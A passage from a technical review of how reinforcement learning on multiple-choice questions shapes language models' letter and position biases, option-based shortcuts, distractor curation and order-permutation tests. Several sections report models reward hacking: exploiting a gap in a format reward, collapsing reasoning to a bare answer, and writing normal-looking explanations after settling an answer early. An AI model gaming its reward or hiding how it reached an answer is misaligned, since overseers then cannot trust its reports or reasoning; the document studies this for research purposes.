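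Both models already preferred A and B before this training. Training with two options strengthened that preference, while training with ten options weakened it and made their choices more even.

An uneven answer key doesn't explain this well. A key that favoured A in the two-option training set would teach the policy to prefer A to B, but it wouldn't raise both letters above the other eight. Guo and colleagues don't report how evenly the correct answers were split between A and B in training, so the policy may also have learned to prefer one of them to the other.

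The preference may be a label bias, in which the policy has learned to favor familiar letters. Only the answers A and B ever earn a reward during two-option training, so the policy may become more likely to write them in general, including when the list is longer.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to look only at the first options, which would be a position bias. In two-option training, the correct answer is always in one of the first two places, so the model only has to compare those two options. If it kept doing this on a ten-option question, it would often stop before reaching the correct answer, much as survey respondents who satisfice settle for an option near the top of a printed list.

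Guo and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these explanations, because A and B were always the first two options. Reversing the letters on the ten-option test, as in the earlier pregnancy example, would separate the explanations. Mishra and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because A was always the first option.

Both explanations describe a change in the answer prior, but the letter counts don't measure that prior directly because they also depend on what the model knows. The correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, so an accurate model chooses the letters evenly, even if it would favour A when guessing. This could account for part of the flattening after ten-option training, which also raised accuracy. It is a weaker explanation for the shift towards A and B. Two-option training left the 14B model's ten-option accuracy almost unchanged, so there is little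 reason to think that this training makes models guess more often on long lists. However, Guo and colleagues did not report letter counts for that model.

### Answering before reasoning

Models can also learn to shorten or skip their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues saw this in Med-RLVR, where they divided the training of their three-billion-parameter model into six stages.

| Stage | Typical response |
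| --- | --- |
| 1 | Short and unstructured, without the required tags |
| 2 | In the correct format, but wordy |
| 3 | In the correct format, with brief reasoning |
| 4 | States the answer at the start of the reasoning, which becomes very short |
| 5 | Reasons step by step before the opening reasoning tag, then puts little more than the answer inside the tags |
| 6 | Reasons inside the tags again, concisely, but still sometimes gives the answer away early |

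In an example from the fourth stage, the question is about a man who has had itchy, watery eyes for a week. The model's entire reasoning is one sentence saying that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment, and its final answer is B. In the fifth stage, the model exploits a gap in the reward rule, which doesn't prevent it from writing its reasoning before the tags.

Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model began wording them differently. Taking points off for wrong answers made early answers more common and slightly reduced accuracy. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that listing the possible answers in the prompt makes this shortcut available, because the model has so few to choose from. They point out that researchers had not reported the shortcut in mathematics or programming.

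The model still learned despite the habit. It matched a model trained on the same questions with ordinary supervised learning, and scored about eight percentage points higher on health questions from MMLU-Pro. The supervised model answered without reasoning, so the first model's reasoning, though shortened, may have given it an advantage.

Stating the answer early is a format habit and doesn't imply a position bias. If the ketotifen option moved from B to D, the model could still name ketotifen in its first sentence and answer D. Conversely, the model in the juice-box example reasoned first and chose A regardless. Zhang and colleagues did not shuffle the options or count the answer letters, so Med-RLVR provides no evidence for or against a position bias.

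Skipping reasoning and favoring certain option positions could still be connected. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias in most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. A policy that learns to skip its reasoning might therefore become more sensitive to the order of the options, but none of these experiments tested that.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes an even more extreme loss of reasoning. The developers trained a Qwen3 model to choose the better of two research ideas, rewarding it for the correct choice and the required format. After about 23,000 training steps, the responses became much longer and the reward fell. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to give an answer in the right format, and the reward returned to its earlier level. The developers call this reward hacking, but the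 model earned just as much without reasoning, so its earlier reasoning had apparently not been helping it choose.

A model may also settle on an answer early, then write an apparently normal explanation without saying so. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on maths and code tasks with deliberate shortcuts. In one case, each maths question was numbered with its own answer. When responses relied on a shortcut, the model's confidence in the final answer tended to be high near the start of the reasoning, while in other responses it grew gradually. The tasks did not involve option lists, so the results don't show that models use option position as a shortcut.

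### When training makes models more consistent

Other experiments find that reward training makes models less sensitive to option order. The broadest comparison is in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a version of GRPO that rewards agreement across option orders and uses ordinary GRPO as one baseline. Ordinary GRPO improved permutation consistency in all 21 combinations of three models and seven benchmarks.

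In four of the benchmarks, the model judges which of two responses is better. For these, consistency is the percentage of pairs on which the model picks the same response in both orders. The other three use four-option questions. The model answers each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, and consistency is the percentage of orders in which it picks its most common answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

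| Benchmark | Before training, direct answer | Before training, with reasoning | After ordinary GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (two responses) | 25.2 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| JudgeBench (two responses) | 34.8 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| PreferenceBench (two responses) | 22.6 | 61.3 | 85.1 |
| RewardBench (two responses) | 31.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| GPQA (four options) | 40.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (four options) | 82.5 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
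| TinyMMLU (four options) | 68.9 | 74.3 | 77.9 |

The main comparison is between the trained model and the original model answering directly. The trained model is 15.6 points more consistent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but prompting the original model to reason already adds 13.9 of those points. Compared with the original model when it reasons, GRPO adds between 0.7 points on RewardBench and 23.8 on PreferenceBench.

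The baseline was also unusual because it trained on reordered questions. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues gave it each four-option question in five orders, including four rotations that put the correct answer at each letter once. They had also selected training questions on which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the options moved. The results show that GRPO can improve consistency under these favourable conditions. There was no comparison model trained on the same questions in a single fixed order, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reordering.

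With two responses, choosing at random gives a consistency of 50% and always answering A gives 0%. Llama's starting consistency of 25.2% on MT-Bench therefore indicates a strong preference for a label or position. With four options, always answering A gives 25%, while choosing at random gives about 36%, because by chance one option comes up more often than the others. Llama's starting consistency of 40.0% on GPQA was only slightly above the random level. After GRPO it was 55.6%, but accuracy had risen only from 27.3% to 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

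Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TinyMMLU, a small sample of MMLU questions, apparently fell from 67.4% to 56.6% after ordinary GRPO, although its consistency rose from 79.6% to 83.7%. These figures conflict with another result, that the model's most common choice was correct on 76% of the questions. Even if the model was perfectly consistent on the other 24%, those questions would contribute only 24 points to its average consistency, so at least 59.7 points must come from questions on which its most common choice was correct. Those points also count towards accuracy, so accuracy can't be below 59.7%. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, so the drop is weak evidence that GRPO harmed the model.

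A higher consistency score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker letter preference. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separately measures how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered and how strongly the changing answers favour particular letters. Dividing out the answer prior, as PriDe does, reduced the preference for particular letters but hardly affected how often answers changed. In Zheng, Yuan and colleagues' results for Llama, GRPO reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct letters from 36.4 to 3.6 points on MT-Bench, the two-response task, but only from 5.6 to 4.2 on GPQA, where the letter or position preference was much smaller to begin with.

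Overall accuracy is even less informative. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) reports that shuffling four-option medical questions changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Many of a model's answers could still have changed, if about as many became correct as became wrong.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used a more specific test on video questions. They kept a model's written reasoning, shuffled the options and asked the model to answer again. On the MMVU benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same answer 31.4% of the time after supervised training and 49.8% after further training with GRPO. On two other benchmarks, this rate rose from 5.9% to 10.4% and from 12.5% to 25.6%.

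Such low scores probably reflect the written reasoning more than a general preference for a position. Huang and colleagues note that the supervised model often ended its reasoning by naming a letter. If the reasoning names C and the options then move, following it leads to a different option. GRPO reduced this problem but also made the final answer slightly less likely to match the reasoning. Agreement on MMVU fell from 82.3% to 79.7%. A related model, Video-R1-7B, reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option on 18.4% of MMVU questions. The mismatch that Mishra and colleagues produced with a skewed answer key can therefore also occur in models whose developers did not intend it.

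Supervised training can reduce letter preferences too. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2 initially chose C too often on questions from the American bar exam. After supervised training on only 75 to 125 examples, its choices were nearly balanced. Llama 3's preference for D also shrank.

This result doesn't carry over directly to RLVR, because supervised training acts differently on a policy that can't judge the content. In the notation of the previous section, supervised training on the correct letters changes the logit of letter i on average in proportion to

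$$q_i - \pi_i$$

The policy therefore settles at choosing each letter as often as that letter is correct in the key. With the earlier key, in which A was correct on 31% of questions, it would choose A 31% of the time, whereas under unscaled reward training it would choose A every time. With a balanced key, supervised training would also remove an existing letter preference, which unscaled reward training leaves unchanged.

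## Picking the answer from the options without solving the question

Shuffling the options and balancing the answer key stop a policy from earning extra reward by favouring a letter or position, but they don't change the wording of the options. If the distractors are easy to rule out, or the correct option is usually the longest, a policy can still use those cues to pick an answer, whatever order the options are in.

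### Ruling out weak distractors

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Paris and Tokyo. With no information about these cities, a policy would guess correctly 25% of the time. If it has learned only that Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan, it can rule out those two and guess between Canberra and Sydney, which raises its accuracy to 50%.

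More generally, ruling out e distractors from n options raises the success rate of a guess from 1/n to 1/(n − e). A ten-option question with eight distractors as weak as Paris is therefore as easy to guess as a two-option question. Replacing Paris and Tokyo with Melbourne and Perth would return this policy's success rate to 25%.

When a question asks for the capital of Australia, Sydney is a strong distractor because it is easy to mistake for the capital, and training can correct that mistake. Paris is a weak distractor because the policy never chooses it, so there is no mistake to correct.

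Eliminating options can require real knowledge. The pregnancy question from Med-RLVR, for example, partly tests whether a candidate can rule out the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy.

### Working backwards from the options

The options also give a policy a short list of answers to try. Suppose the task is to solve x³ − 2x = 21, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Substituting each value into the left side gives 4, 21, 56 and 115, so the answer is 3. The arithmetic is valid and the method always works, but the policy has practised checking solutions instead of finding them. A judge that looks for flawed reasoning, like the one Guo and colleagues used to measure spurious rewards, might find nothing wrong.

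Some developers prompt models to use this technique. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for a multiple-choice specialist that recommends eliminating impossible options and substituting options back into the problem. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), optimisation produced similar advice. The original prompt for four-option physics problems told the model to identify the relevant principles and work through the reasoning. By training step 500, the prompt also told the model to use the simplest standard model "that matches the choices", and to recheck its work if the result was many orders of magnitude from every option. This is good exam technique, but it doesn't help someone calculate an unknown quantity without a list of possible values.

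*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that RLVR encourages models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this gets the same reward as a full derivation and is always better than giving up. The paper does not test this with a training experiment. Open-ended questions create the same incentive, but multiple choice makes the correct answer much easier to find because it is one of the options.

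### Length and detail

A policy can also use features of the options that have little to do with the subject. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o lengthen options without adding hints, for example by changing "Paris" to "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The table shows the effect on MMLU accuracy (%) for models that answered without reasoning first.

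| Model | Original options | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

People checked 100 of the rewritten questions and found a change of meaning in only one, so extra hints probably don't explain the pattern. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong options, the models tended to choose the correct one, which was now the shortest. So the models may have favoured an option that stood out, rather than length itself.

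Models that reason first can show a similar preference. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models that accept images. Each question offered four possible descriptions of a picture. The table gives percentage accuracy on pictures of birds when the descriptions did not name the species.

| Length of the options | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
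| --- | --- | --- |
| All long | 71.7 | 65.3 |
| All short | 66.0 | 54.5 |
| Correct option short, others long | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| Correct option long, others short | 91.0 | 80.0 |

The long descriptions differed in more than length, because they also mentioned more visible features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% with a short correct option whether the distractors were short or long, so its lower score than in the all-long version could come from having less detail to match against the picture. Missing detail can't explain o4-mini's results, because its accuracy fell by another 21.7 points when only the distractors became longer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also found that blurring the pictures strengthened the preference for long options. Letter preferences likewise matter most when a model is unsure of the answer.

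Neither study trained models with rewards. In RLVR, a preference for long options would raise the reward above chance only if the correct option tended to be longer than the others, just as a preference for A does so only if A is correct unusually often. If the longest option were correct on 40% of four-option questions, a policy that always chose it would receive the accuracy reward 40% of the time, even if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters.

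### Answering without the question

One way to find out how much the options give away is to hide the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks under several conditions:

- the options without the question;
- the question without the options, so that the model had to write its own answer;
- the question and the options together;
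- the question alone, followed by the options once the model had reasoned and answered.

They define exploitation as the accuracy a model gains from seeing the options, beyond what it would gain by guessing. Suppose a model answers a share A_FT of questions correctly without options. If it kept those answers and guessed blindly among k options on the rest, its accuracy would be

$$A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}$$

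Exploitation, E, is the model's actual accuracy with the options, A_MC, minus this amount. Rearranging gives Raman and colleagues' formula:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)$$

For example, suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options. With the options, it should reach 70% by guessing on the rest. If it reaches 85%, its exploitation is 15 percentage points.

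Nearly every model did better with the options than guessing would predict, and reasoning models generally gained more than others. One harmless explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the closest option, which happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options. Grading may also explain some of the gap. A program graded the written answers by comparing numbers or simplified expressions, so it could have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected form.

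The options-only condition avoids that grading problem. Qwen3-32B scored 13 percentage points above chance without seeing any questions, and even the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. The options revealed far more about the answers on some benchmarks than on others. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without the question, compared with 50% for chance.

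Raman and colleagues then asked whether seeing the options helps in other ways when the question is also present. They compared models reasoning with the options in view to models reasoning before they saw the options, then choosing a letter without further reasoning. They subtracted what each model gained from the options alone, and counted the second method as correct if either the written answer or the chosen letter was right. All but one of the models tested this way still did better with the options in view. The test excluded most reasoning models, which can't choose a letter without reasoning again, but included the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off.

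Another test added "No other option is correct" to every list. It replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a distractor in the rest. When the models saw only the options, the reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But the reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and in their written reasoning they often treated the task as a trick question. The smaller lead therefore reflects both a new bias and the loss of useful clues.

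Similar problems affect questions about images and videos. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) found that models averaged 51.6% accuracy when they saw only the image or video and the options, and 61.1% when they also saw the question. Choosing the option whose text best matched the picture gave 42.1%. If the options for a kitchen scene are "a kettle", "a camel" and "a violin", a model can identify the answer to most questions about the scene without reading them.

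### Inferring the missing question

A model that scores well without seeing the question is not necessarily using shallow clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. Prompting models to reason, or turning their reasoning on, significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the options, and in 25 when they also saw the question.

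To see how the models chose, the researchers classified 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC questions.

| Strategy | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling facts | Picks an option that is a true statement |
| Elimination | Discards options that contain false claims |
| Finding patterns | Notices, for example, that three options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses what the question was, then answers it |
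| Shallow clues | Picks 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

Some responses used shallow clues, but the other strategies were more common. On ARC, responses that used shallow clues were more likely to be wrong. When a model inferred a question and chose the correct option, the inferred question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong option.

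A model's written reasoning may not show how it chose its answer, so the researchers checked, among other things, that models mentioned obvious changes to the options or changed their answers in response. Memory is another possible explanation, because a model could have recalled part of a question from its training data even though no inferred question exactly matched the original. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BenchMarker* that 45% of the MMLU questions they sampled appear online.

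*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to define a shortcut. It flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the original. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of questions from the options alone, but only 6% met both conditions.

This definition makes sense for benchmarks but is less suitable for training. A model that infers a question from its options is using knowledge of the subject, but it may not be learning to use the details in the stem. In the pregnancy question, a model can guess from the list of antibiotics that the question is about treating an infection, but it has to read the stem to learn that the patient is pregnant and has no sign of a kidney infection.

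Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also give an example of a shortcut that is easy to fix. A question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

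A small experiment compared GRPO with supervised training on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GRPO led to higher accuracy when the model saw the question, but had little advantage when the model saw only the options. This suggests that reward training doesn't inevitably make a model much better at exploiting options. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with training questions chosen for their weak distractors.

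### Training with weak and strong distractors

Guo and colleagues tested weak distractors directly by repeating their two-option MMLU-Pro training with distractors of different strengths. To measure a distractor's strength, they sampled eight answers from a model and calculated

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{number of times the model chose this distractor}}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

If three of the eight answers were wrong and two of those chose the same distractor, its strength would be 0.67. If none were wrong, every distractor would have strength zero. The researchers then kept only the weakest or only the strongest distractor for each question. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ten-option test when the strengths were calculated from each model's own answers, alongside the earlier results for a random distractor and for all nine.

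| Distractors in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest one | 39.87 | 49.36 |
| Random one | 46.66 | 52.44 |
| Strongest one | 46.98 | 53.22 |
| All nine | 50.07 | 58.61 |

The gap between the weakest and strongest distractors is 7.1 points for Qwen2 and 3.9 for Llama. Both versions had two options, so the number of options can't explain the gap. Most of it comes from the harm done by weak distractors, since the strongest were less than a point better than random ones. Choosing the strongest distractor didn't make up for losing the other eight.

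With weak distractors, the models were soon answering many questions correctly in every sample, and their responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models were skipping detailed reasoning. That fits the idea that weak distractors reward shortcuts, but the models may also have learned less because GRPO gets no signal from questions they always answer correctly. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

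Distractors that attracted the model being trained were the most useful. Those that attracted DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, gave slightly worse results than random ones, at 46.41% for Qwen2 and 51.13% for Llama. Guo and colleagues think a model learns more from distractors that match its own errors. Another possibility is that a strong model makes fewer simple mistakes, so the distractors it chooses are more likely to be defensible answers.

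### Iterative Distractor Curation

Based on these results, Guo and colleagues developed Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which rewrites distractors before training while keeping the stem and the correct answer. It works as follows:

1. The model to be trained answers the question several times without writing out its reasoning. IDC keeps every distractor that attracts at least one answer.
2. If this leaves gaps in the list, a generator model writes new distractors to fill them. The model answers again, and IDC keeps the new distractors that attract answers.
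3. Once the list is full, the generator writes one new distractor, which takes the place of the weakest existing one in a further test. IDC keeps the replacement only if it is stronger.
4. IDC repeats step 2 or 3, depending on whether the list is full, for seven rounds in total.
5. It then selects the version with the most distractors that attracted answers. If several versions tie, it picks the one on which the model was least accurate. Original distractors fill any remaining gaps.

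Suppose the model answers the question about Australia with Canberra five times and Sydney three times. IDC keeps Sydney, drops Paris and Tokyo, and has the generator write two new distractors, Melbourne and Perth. If the model then answers Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once, IDC keeps Melbourne and has the generator replace Perth.

They trained on the medical question set MedQA and tested the models on five medical benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy before training, after ordinary training on the original questions, and after training on the IDC versions.

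| Benchmark | Qwen2, untrained | Qwen2, ordinary | Qwen2, IDC | Llama, untrained | Llama, ordinary | Llama, IDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 47.21 | 49.25 | 49.80 | 59.07 | 62.14 | 66.14 |
| SuperGPQA (clinical) | 25.62 | 25.53 | 27.91 | 33.25 | 33.58 | 35.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 44.38 | 46.21 | 49.51 | 58.56 | 57.46 | 60.76 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.24 | 10.98 | 11.88 | 14.29 | 16.29 | 19.31 |
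| PubMedQA | 69.50 | 72.50 | 74.00 | 78.00 | 77.80 | 77.60 |
| Average | 39.39 | 40.89 | 42.62 | 48.63 | 49.45 | 51.90 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise average gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points over the untrained models. Ordinary training is the fairer baseline, and IDC beats it by 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama. IDC also did better on average than training with the options removed.

The exception is Llama's score on PubMedQA, which was less than half a point lower after IDC than after ordinary training or no training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to PubMedQA's short-answer format, which favours models trained without options, but the differences are so small that they may mean little.

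The repeated runs don't confirm IDC's advantage over ordinary training. IDC's averages were stable over three runs, at about 42.6% and 51.8%, but the results labelled as ordinary training average 39.3% and 48.6%, almost exactly the scores of the untrained models in the main experiment. In a separate experiment on law questions, also averaged over three runs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 61.7% before training, 68.3% after ordinary training and 71.1% after IDC, though the test had only about 100 questions.

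IDC doesn't need a stronger model to write the distractors. When the models wrote their own, Qwen2 averaged 42.39% and Llama averaged 52.49%, close to the results with a 32-billion-parameter generator. The process took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

### Harder distractors and ambiguous questions

Raman and colleagues doubt that harder distractors are enough to stop models from exploiting the options. They compared models' accuracy on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, when the models saw only the options. Because the odds of a lucky guess differ between the two tests, they rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect accuracy. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU but still beat chance, and two Mistral models scored higher.

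These results don't contradict Guo and colleagues' findings. IDC tests each distractor on the model it will train, while MMLU-Pro's distractors were not selected to attract each model Raman and colleagues tested. But IDC has no options-only test, so it is unclear how much its new distractors still reveal about the correct answer.

Harder distractors can also make a question unfair. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but one distractor, "does not change", means the same thing. *BenchMarker* estimates that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have a distractor that is also correct, compared with 10% in MMLU. The share with an implausible distractor also rose, from 7% to 17%.

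MMLU-Pro's longer option lists could by themselves explain the increase in questions with faulty distractors, which Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues blame on the use of language models to write distractors. A typical MMLU-Pro question has nine distractors, compared with three in MMLU. If each distractor had the same independent chance of a fault as in MMLU, about 27% of questions would have at least one distractor that was also correct, and about 20% would have at least one that was implausible.

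IDC has the same risk, and its selection rule may increase it. The rule favors distractors that attract many answers and lower the model's measured accuracy, and a distractor that is also correct will do both. IDC therefore uses a language model to check whether each new distractor means the same as the correct answer. In a run on 5,000 questions, this check found 652 such candidates, affecting 222 questions (4.4%). One was thiamine, which is another name for the correct answer, vitamin B1.

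The check rejects a distractor only if it means the same thing as the correct answer, so it could miss a different drug that would treat the patient equally well. A policy that reasons soundly and chooses each drug half the time will then earn the reward only half the time. When it doesn't earn the reward, the update will make its correct reasoning less likely.

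## Tests that detect reliance on position and format

An experimenter can put the same question to a model with the options in every possible order and see which answers change. If each version arrives in a separate prompt, the model has no memory of the others. A survey respondent may remember the question, so survey researchers normally have to compare two groups of people who see the options in different orders, a method called a split ballot. Checking a model's answers question by question also reveals opposite habits that would cancel out in a split ballot.

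A model that samples its output may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. The experimenter therefore has to turn sampling off, or run the same option order several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

### Reversing and rotating the options

Reversing the answer options takes the fewest prompts of any test, only two per question. It suits ordered scales, which would look odd if shuffled. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI distorts the messages people send through it, reversed a scale running from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The order had some effect on the detailed results, but the summary measure changed only from 0.570 to 0.584.

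Reversing the order of four options swaps the first with the last and the second with the third. This exposes a preference for early or late places. But the middle options stay in the middle, so reversal can't reveal a preference for the middle, which Attali and Bar-Hillel found in human examinees. *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, which covers 41 open models, suggests that this limitation is serious. On four-option questions, the part of a model's preference that was the same for mirrored places, which reversal can't detect, was on average about half as large as the whole preference.

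Rotation puts every option in every position, so it detects a preference for middle positions, but it keeps most adjacent options in the same sequence. In the left-hand column below, X comes directly after W in three of the four orders. If W is an absurd answer that makes X look sensible, X keeps most of that advantage.

| Order | Rotation | Balanced neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z |
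| 2 | X, Y, Z, W | X, Z, W, Y |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X | Z, Y, X, W |
| 4 | Z, W, X, Y | Y, W, Z, X |

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added a reversed order to their four rotations for this reason. The right-hand column follows the design in *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) and solves the problem without a fifth prompt. Each option appears once in each position and comes directly after every other option exactly once.

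Four options have 24 possible orders, and testing all of them covers every arrangement of neighbouring options. The number of orders grows quickly, though, and ten options have 3,628,800. A smaller set of orders can miss some order-sensitive questions, but any question whose answer changes within that set would also change in the full test. The share of questions whose answers change under four rotations is therefore a minimum for the share that would change under all 24 orders.

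### Counting the changes

Permutation consistency is the share of answer orders in which a model picks the option it chooses most often. A model that picks Canberra in 18 of 24 orders and Sydney in the other six scores 75%, regardless of which letters labeled the cities. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes at least once. It tends to rise with the number of orders tested, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of orders aren't comparable.

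Neither measure reveals which letters the model favours. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* connects the flip rate to letter preference with an exact formula. If every option appears equally often in every place, a question with a stable answer contributes equally to every letter. Any unevenness in the letter counts must come from the questions that flip:

$$\text{SD of all letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD of letter shares on flipping questions}$$

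In this invented example, two models have the same overall letter preference for different reasons.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Share of A on questions that flip | 40% | 85% |
| Share of each other letter on those questions | 20% | 5% |
| Share of A over all questions | 31% | 31% |
| SD of all letter shares | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

Model 1 is often unsure and then leans slightly towards A, while Model 2 is rarely unsure but then nearly always answers A. Reward training could change how often a model is unsure or how strongly it favors A when it is, and a single bias score wouldn't show which had changed.

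Accuracy also limits the flip rate. A question can flip only if the model answers it wrong in at least one order, so a model that is 95% accurate over four rotations can flip on at most 20% of questions. Across the models and benchmarks in the study, the flip rate tended to fall as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). A policy may therefore become more consistent during training because it has learned more of the subject. It can also become consistently wrong, so a consistency score should be reported with an accuracy score.

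### What one ordering can show

Sometimes the only evidence is a single run in a single order. The system in *PageRecall* answered A on 8 questions, B on 8, C on 12 and D on 22. If the 50 correct answers were spread evenly, each letter would have an expected count of 12.5. A chi-square test adds up the squared differences from that count, each divided by 12.5:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(8-12.5)^2 + (8-12.5)^2 + (12-12.5)^2 + (22-12.5)^2}{12.5} = 10.48$$

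The test has three degrees of freedom because the total and any three of the counts determine the fourth. So a value of 10.48 or more would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.015).

This apparently good evidence of a bias depends on assuming an even key, which the system's later results contradict. After a correction, the system got 46 of the 50 questions right and answered D 20 times. At most four of those D answers can be wrong, so D must be correct on at least 16 questions. The most even key that fits the final results has D correct 16 times, C 13 times, and A and B 10 or 11 times each. Against that key, the original counts give a chi-square of only about 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.3.

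The correction provides some separate evidence. The developer asked each question twice more, once with the options reversed and once with them rotated, then took a majority vote over the three versions. Four answers changed, all from wrong to right, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. But majority voting can correct random errors as well as biased ones, and D's count fell by only two, so not all four changes moved an answer away from D.

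This test couldn't show whether the system preferred the letter D or the last position, because D was always the last option and the reordered versions moved only the answer texts.

### Moving letters and places separately

To separate the two habits, an experimenter has to vary the letters independently of the positions. The table shows how a model that always answers D and a model that always picks the last option would respond to four versions of one question.

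| What moves | List | Always D | Always last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A. Canberra, B. Sydney, C. Melbourne, D. Perth | Perth | Perth |
| Texts, under fixed letters | A. Perth, B. Melbourne, C. Sydney, D. Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Letters only | D. Canberra, C. Sydney, B. Melbourne, A. Perth | Canberra | Perth |
| Order only, each city keeping its letter | D. Perth, C. Melbourne, B. Sydney, A. Canberra | Perth | Canberra |

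Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with all three kinds of change after training it with their permutation-aware version of GRPO. These results are for three of their seven benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Measure | Letters only | Order only | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench | Consistency | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| JudgeBench | Accuracy | 56.3 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
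| PreferenceBench | Consistency | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| PreferenceBench | Accuracy | 74.9 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Consistency | 95.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 80.7 | 80.9 | 89.3 |

On JudgeBench, swapping only the letters left 79.0% of the model's choices unchanged, while swapping only the order of the answers left 45.5% unchanged. Random choice would leave 50% unchanged. The remaining bias on this benchmark therefore depends much more on position than on letter.

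The PreferenceBench results are harder to interpret. When letters or places moved alone, the model was less consistent and about 12 points less accurate than when both moved together, as they had in training. Lists with letters out of sequence may confuse a model, which would lower its consistency even if it had no preference for a letter or place. This is less of a concern for JudgeBench, where accuracy barely changed. The model had also been trained with a method designed to remove the bias, so the results don't show how ordinary GRPO's effects divide between letters and places.

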